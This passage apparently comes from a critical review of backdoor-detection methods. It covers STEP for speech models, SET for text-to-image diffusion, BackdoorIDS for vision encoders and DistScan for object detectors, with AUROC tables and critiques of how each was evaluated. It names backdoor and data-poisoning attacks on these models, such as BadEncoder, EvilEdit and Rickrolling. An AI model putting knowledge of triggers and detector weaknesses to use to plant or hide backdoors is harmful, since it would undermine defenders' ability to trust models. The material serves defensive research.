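On a model that recognises 251 speakers, the average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.979. At the threshold where the rates of missed triggers and false alarms were equal, both averaged 4.54%. Three of the attacks show why the detector needs both kinds of disturbance:

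| Trigger | Mixing only | Distortion only | Both | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.998 | 0.895 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.766 |
| Room echo | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 | 0.762 |

Mixing measures how stable a prediction remains while the trigger dominates, as STRIP does in image classifiers. Distortion instead measures how easily the prediction changes when the trigger is disrupted. The closest parallel to distortion is Fu and colleagues' result for warped traffic signs, where weak noise probably disrupted the warp.

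The paper describes TeCo, an image detector, as flagging unusually stable predictions. Its average AUROC on these recordings was 0.228, so triggered speech was usually less stable than clean speech. The paper's explanation is that the distortions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers, but that would make triggered speech more stable. Scaled prediction consistency failed because volume was normalised. On a speaker-verification system without this step, its AUROC was above 0.98.

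STEP also worked with other speech models, although its AUROC fell to 0.926 and 0.915 for two networks that recognise spoken commands. In a meeting room, the researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every recording that still activated the backdoor, but the test included no clean recordings, so it could not measure false alarms. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data. The researchers did not test models that transcribe speech, which output a sentence instead of one label.

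### Text-to-image models: scaling the attention to the prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which each part of the developing image gives every token a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer averages the tokens' information using those weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, detect triggered prompts by multiplying the scores by a factor λ:

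response(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

where S holds the scores and V the tokens' information. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their normal weights are 73% and 27%. With λ = 0.2 the weights become nearly equal, at 55% and 45%, and with λ = 7 the first token receives 99.9%.

The detector, SET, uses five values of λ between 0.2 and 20. For each value, it measures the mean squared difference between the scaled and normal responses in several layers during the first five steps. A small network learns from 1,000 clean prompts to map these differences into a compact region, and SET flags any prompt whose differences map outside it.

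SET flags both unusually strong and unusually weak responses because triggered prompts don't always produce stronger responses than clean ones. Li and colleagues prove that near λ = 1, the average difference grows as Γ(λ − 1)², where the constant Γ can be larger for triggered or clean prompts, depending on the attack. The theorem doesn't prove that the constants differ, and it doesn't cover values of λ as far from 1 as 0.2 or 20. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4. DAA-S has the best average AUROC of the earlier detectors.

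| Attack | SET, AUROC | DAA-S, AUROC | SET, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (lookalike characters) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.996 | 0.820 | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 0.999 | 0.973 | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 0.834 | 0.766 | 65.1% |
| IBA (sentence structure) | 0.929 | 0.783 | 64.9% |
| Average | 0.951 | 0.860 | 84.8% |

For IBA, SET ranks most triggered prompts above clean ones, yet its accuracy is only 15 points better than guessing. The boundary it learned from clean prompts must be in the wrong place for this attack. In the EvilEdit test, every triggered prompt mentioned a "beautiful cat", while the clean prompts were a random selection. A detector could do well by responding to mentions of cats, so the test needed clean prompts about cats as a control.

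SET takes the idea of scaling from scaled prediction consistency and IBD-PSC, but the property it measures is only similar to theirs. Those methods check whether the predicted class stays constant. SET has no predicted class to check, so it looks for any abnormal response inside the model, and this requires access to the weights.

### Vision encoders: masking until the trigger fails

A pretrained vision encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other systems use to classify or describe it. The encoder itself may have no classes. Attackers train it to give triggered images embeddings close to that of a chosen target. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, detect such images by gradually covering them up:

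1. Divide the image into a 16×16 grid and mask the squares one by one in random order, stopping when three-quarters are covered.
2. Compute the embedding after each step.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a factor s.
4. Group the embeddings, using the result as the distance within which neighbours belong together. Flag the image if there is more than one group.

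Masking more of the squares that show a frog in a clean image changes the image's embedding gradually. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes while the trigger still works, because the frog has little effect on the encoder's output. Once the mask disables the trigger, the embedding jumps to one that represents what remains of the frog, creating a second group of embeddings.

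This is essentially the same property as local smoothness around triggered images, but BackdoorIDS measures it in the embedding instead of the predicted class, and continues until the embedding is no longer stable.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Accuracy without detector | Accuracy with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
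| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | – | – |

The accuracy columns refer to clean images, and in the last one, every flagged image counts as an error. BadVision attacks a model that writes captions, so it has no accuracy figure. About half of the DRUPE images that the detector missed did not activate the backdoor, so that row is less worrying than it looks.

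The false alarms are a more serious problem. In these tests 5% of the images carried a trigger, and at that rate only about 22% of the alarms for BadEncoder would be correct. Few users would accept a filter that rejects between 17% and 28% of their ordinary images, though Huang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable for the sake of security. They set s to 5 for ResNets trained from scratch and to 50 for large pretrained models. A defender with an unfamiliar encoder would need some clean images to choose between these values, although they call the method zero-shot, meaning that it needs no other data.

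### Object detectors: a shift on clean images

The method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, called DistScan, judges a whole model using only clean images. DistScan takes the class shares, q, of all proposed boxes with confidence above 0.0005, before the detector discards duplicates, and compares them with the class shares in the training data, p. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

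JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Suppose the training objects are 50% cars, 30% people and 20% bicycles. If a clean model's boxes are 48% cars, 31% people and 21% bicycles, the divergence is 0.0002. If a backdoored model's boxes are 30% cars, 55% people and 15% bicycles, the divergence is 0.033.

Attacks with a target class usually raised that class's share, as one would expect from image classifiers, where random features also lead to the target class. The effect is similar, but here it appears on ordinary images without noise. Attacks that made every object disappear, or filled the scene with false objects, shifted the shares of many classes at once. These attacks have no single target class, so they have no direct equivalent among the signatures of image classifiers.

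The average detection accuracy was 96.99% on 72 clean and 216 backdoored models across two architectures and two datasets. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same models. For one combination of architecture and dataset, the false positive rate was 5.6% for one attack and zero for the other two. The clean models were the same for all three attacks, so the threshold must have changed with the attack. In an appendix, they test a threshold chosen from clean models only, which is closer to what a defender could do.

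DistScan's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. For Faster R-CNN, which classifies each proposed region separately, DistScan needs images cropped to single objects. With full images, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 96.3% to 67.6%. On the other dataset, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. On 360 further models, with other attacks and architectures, the mean AUROC was 0.87.
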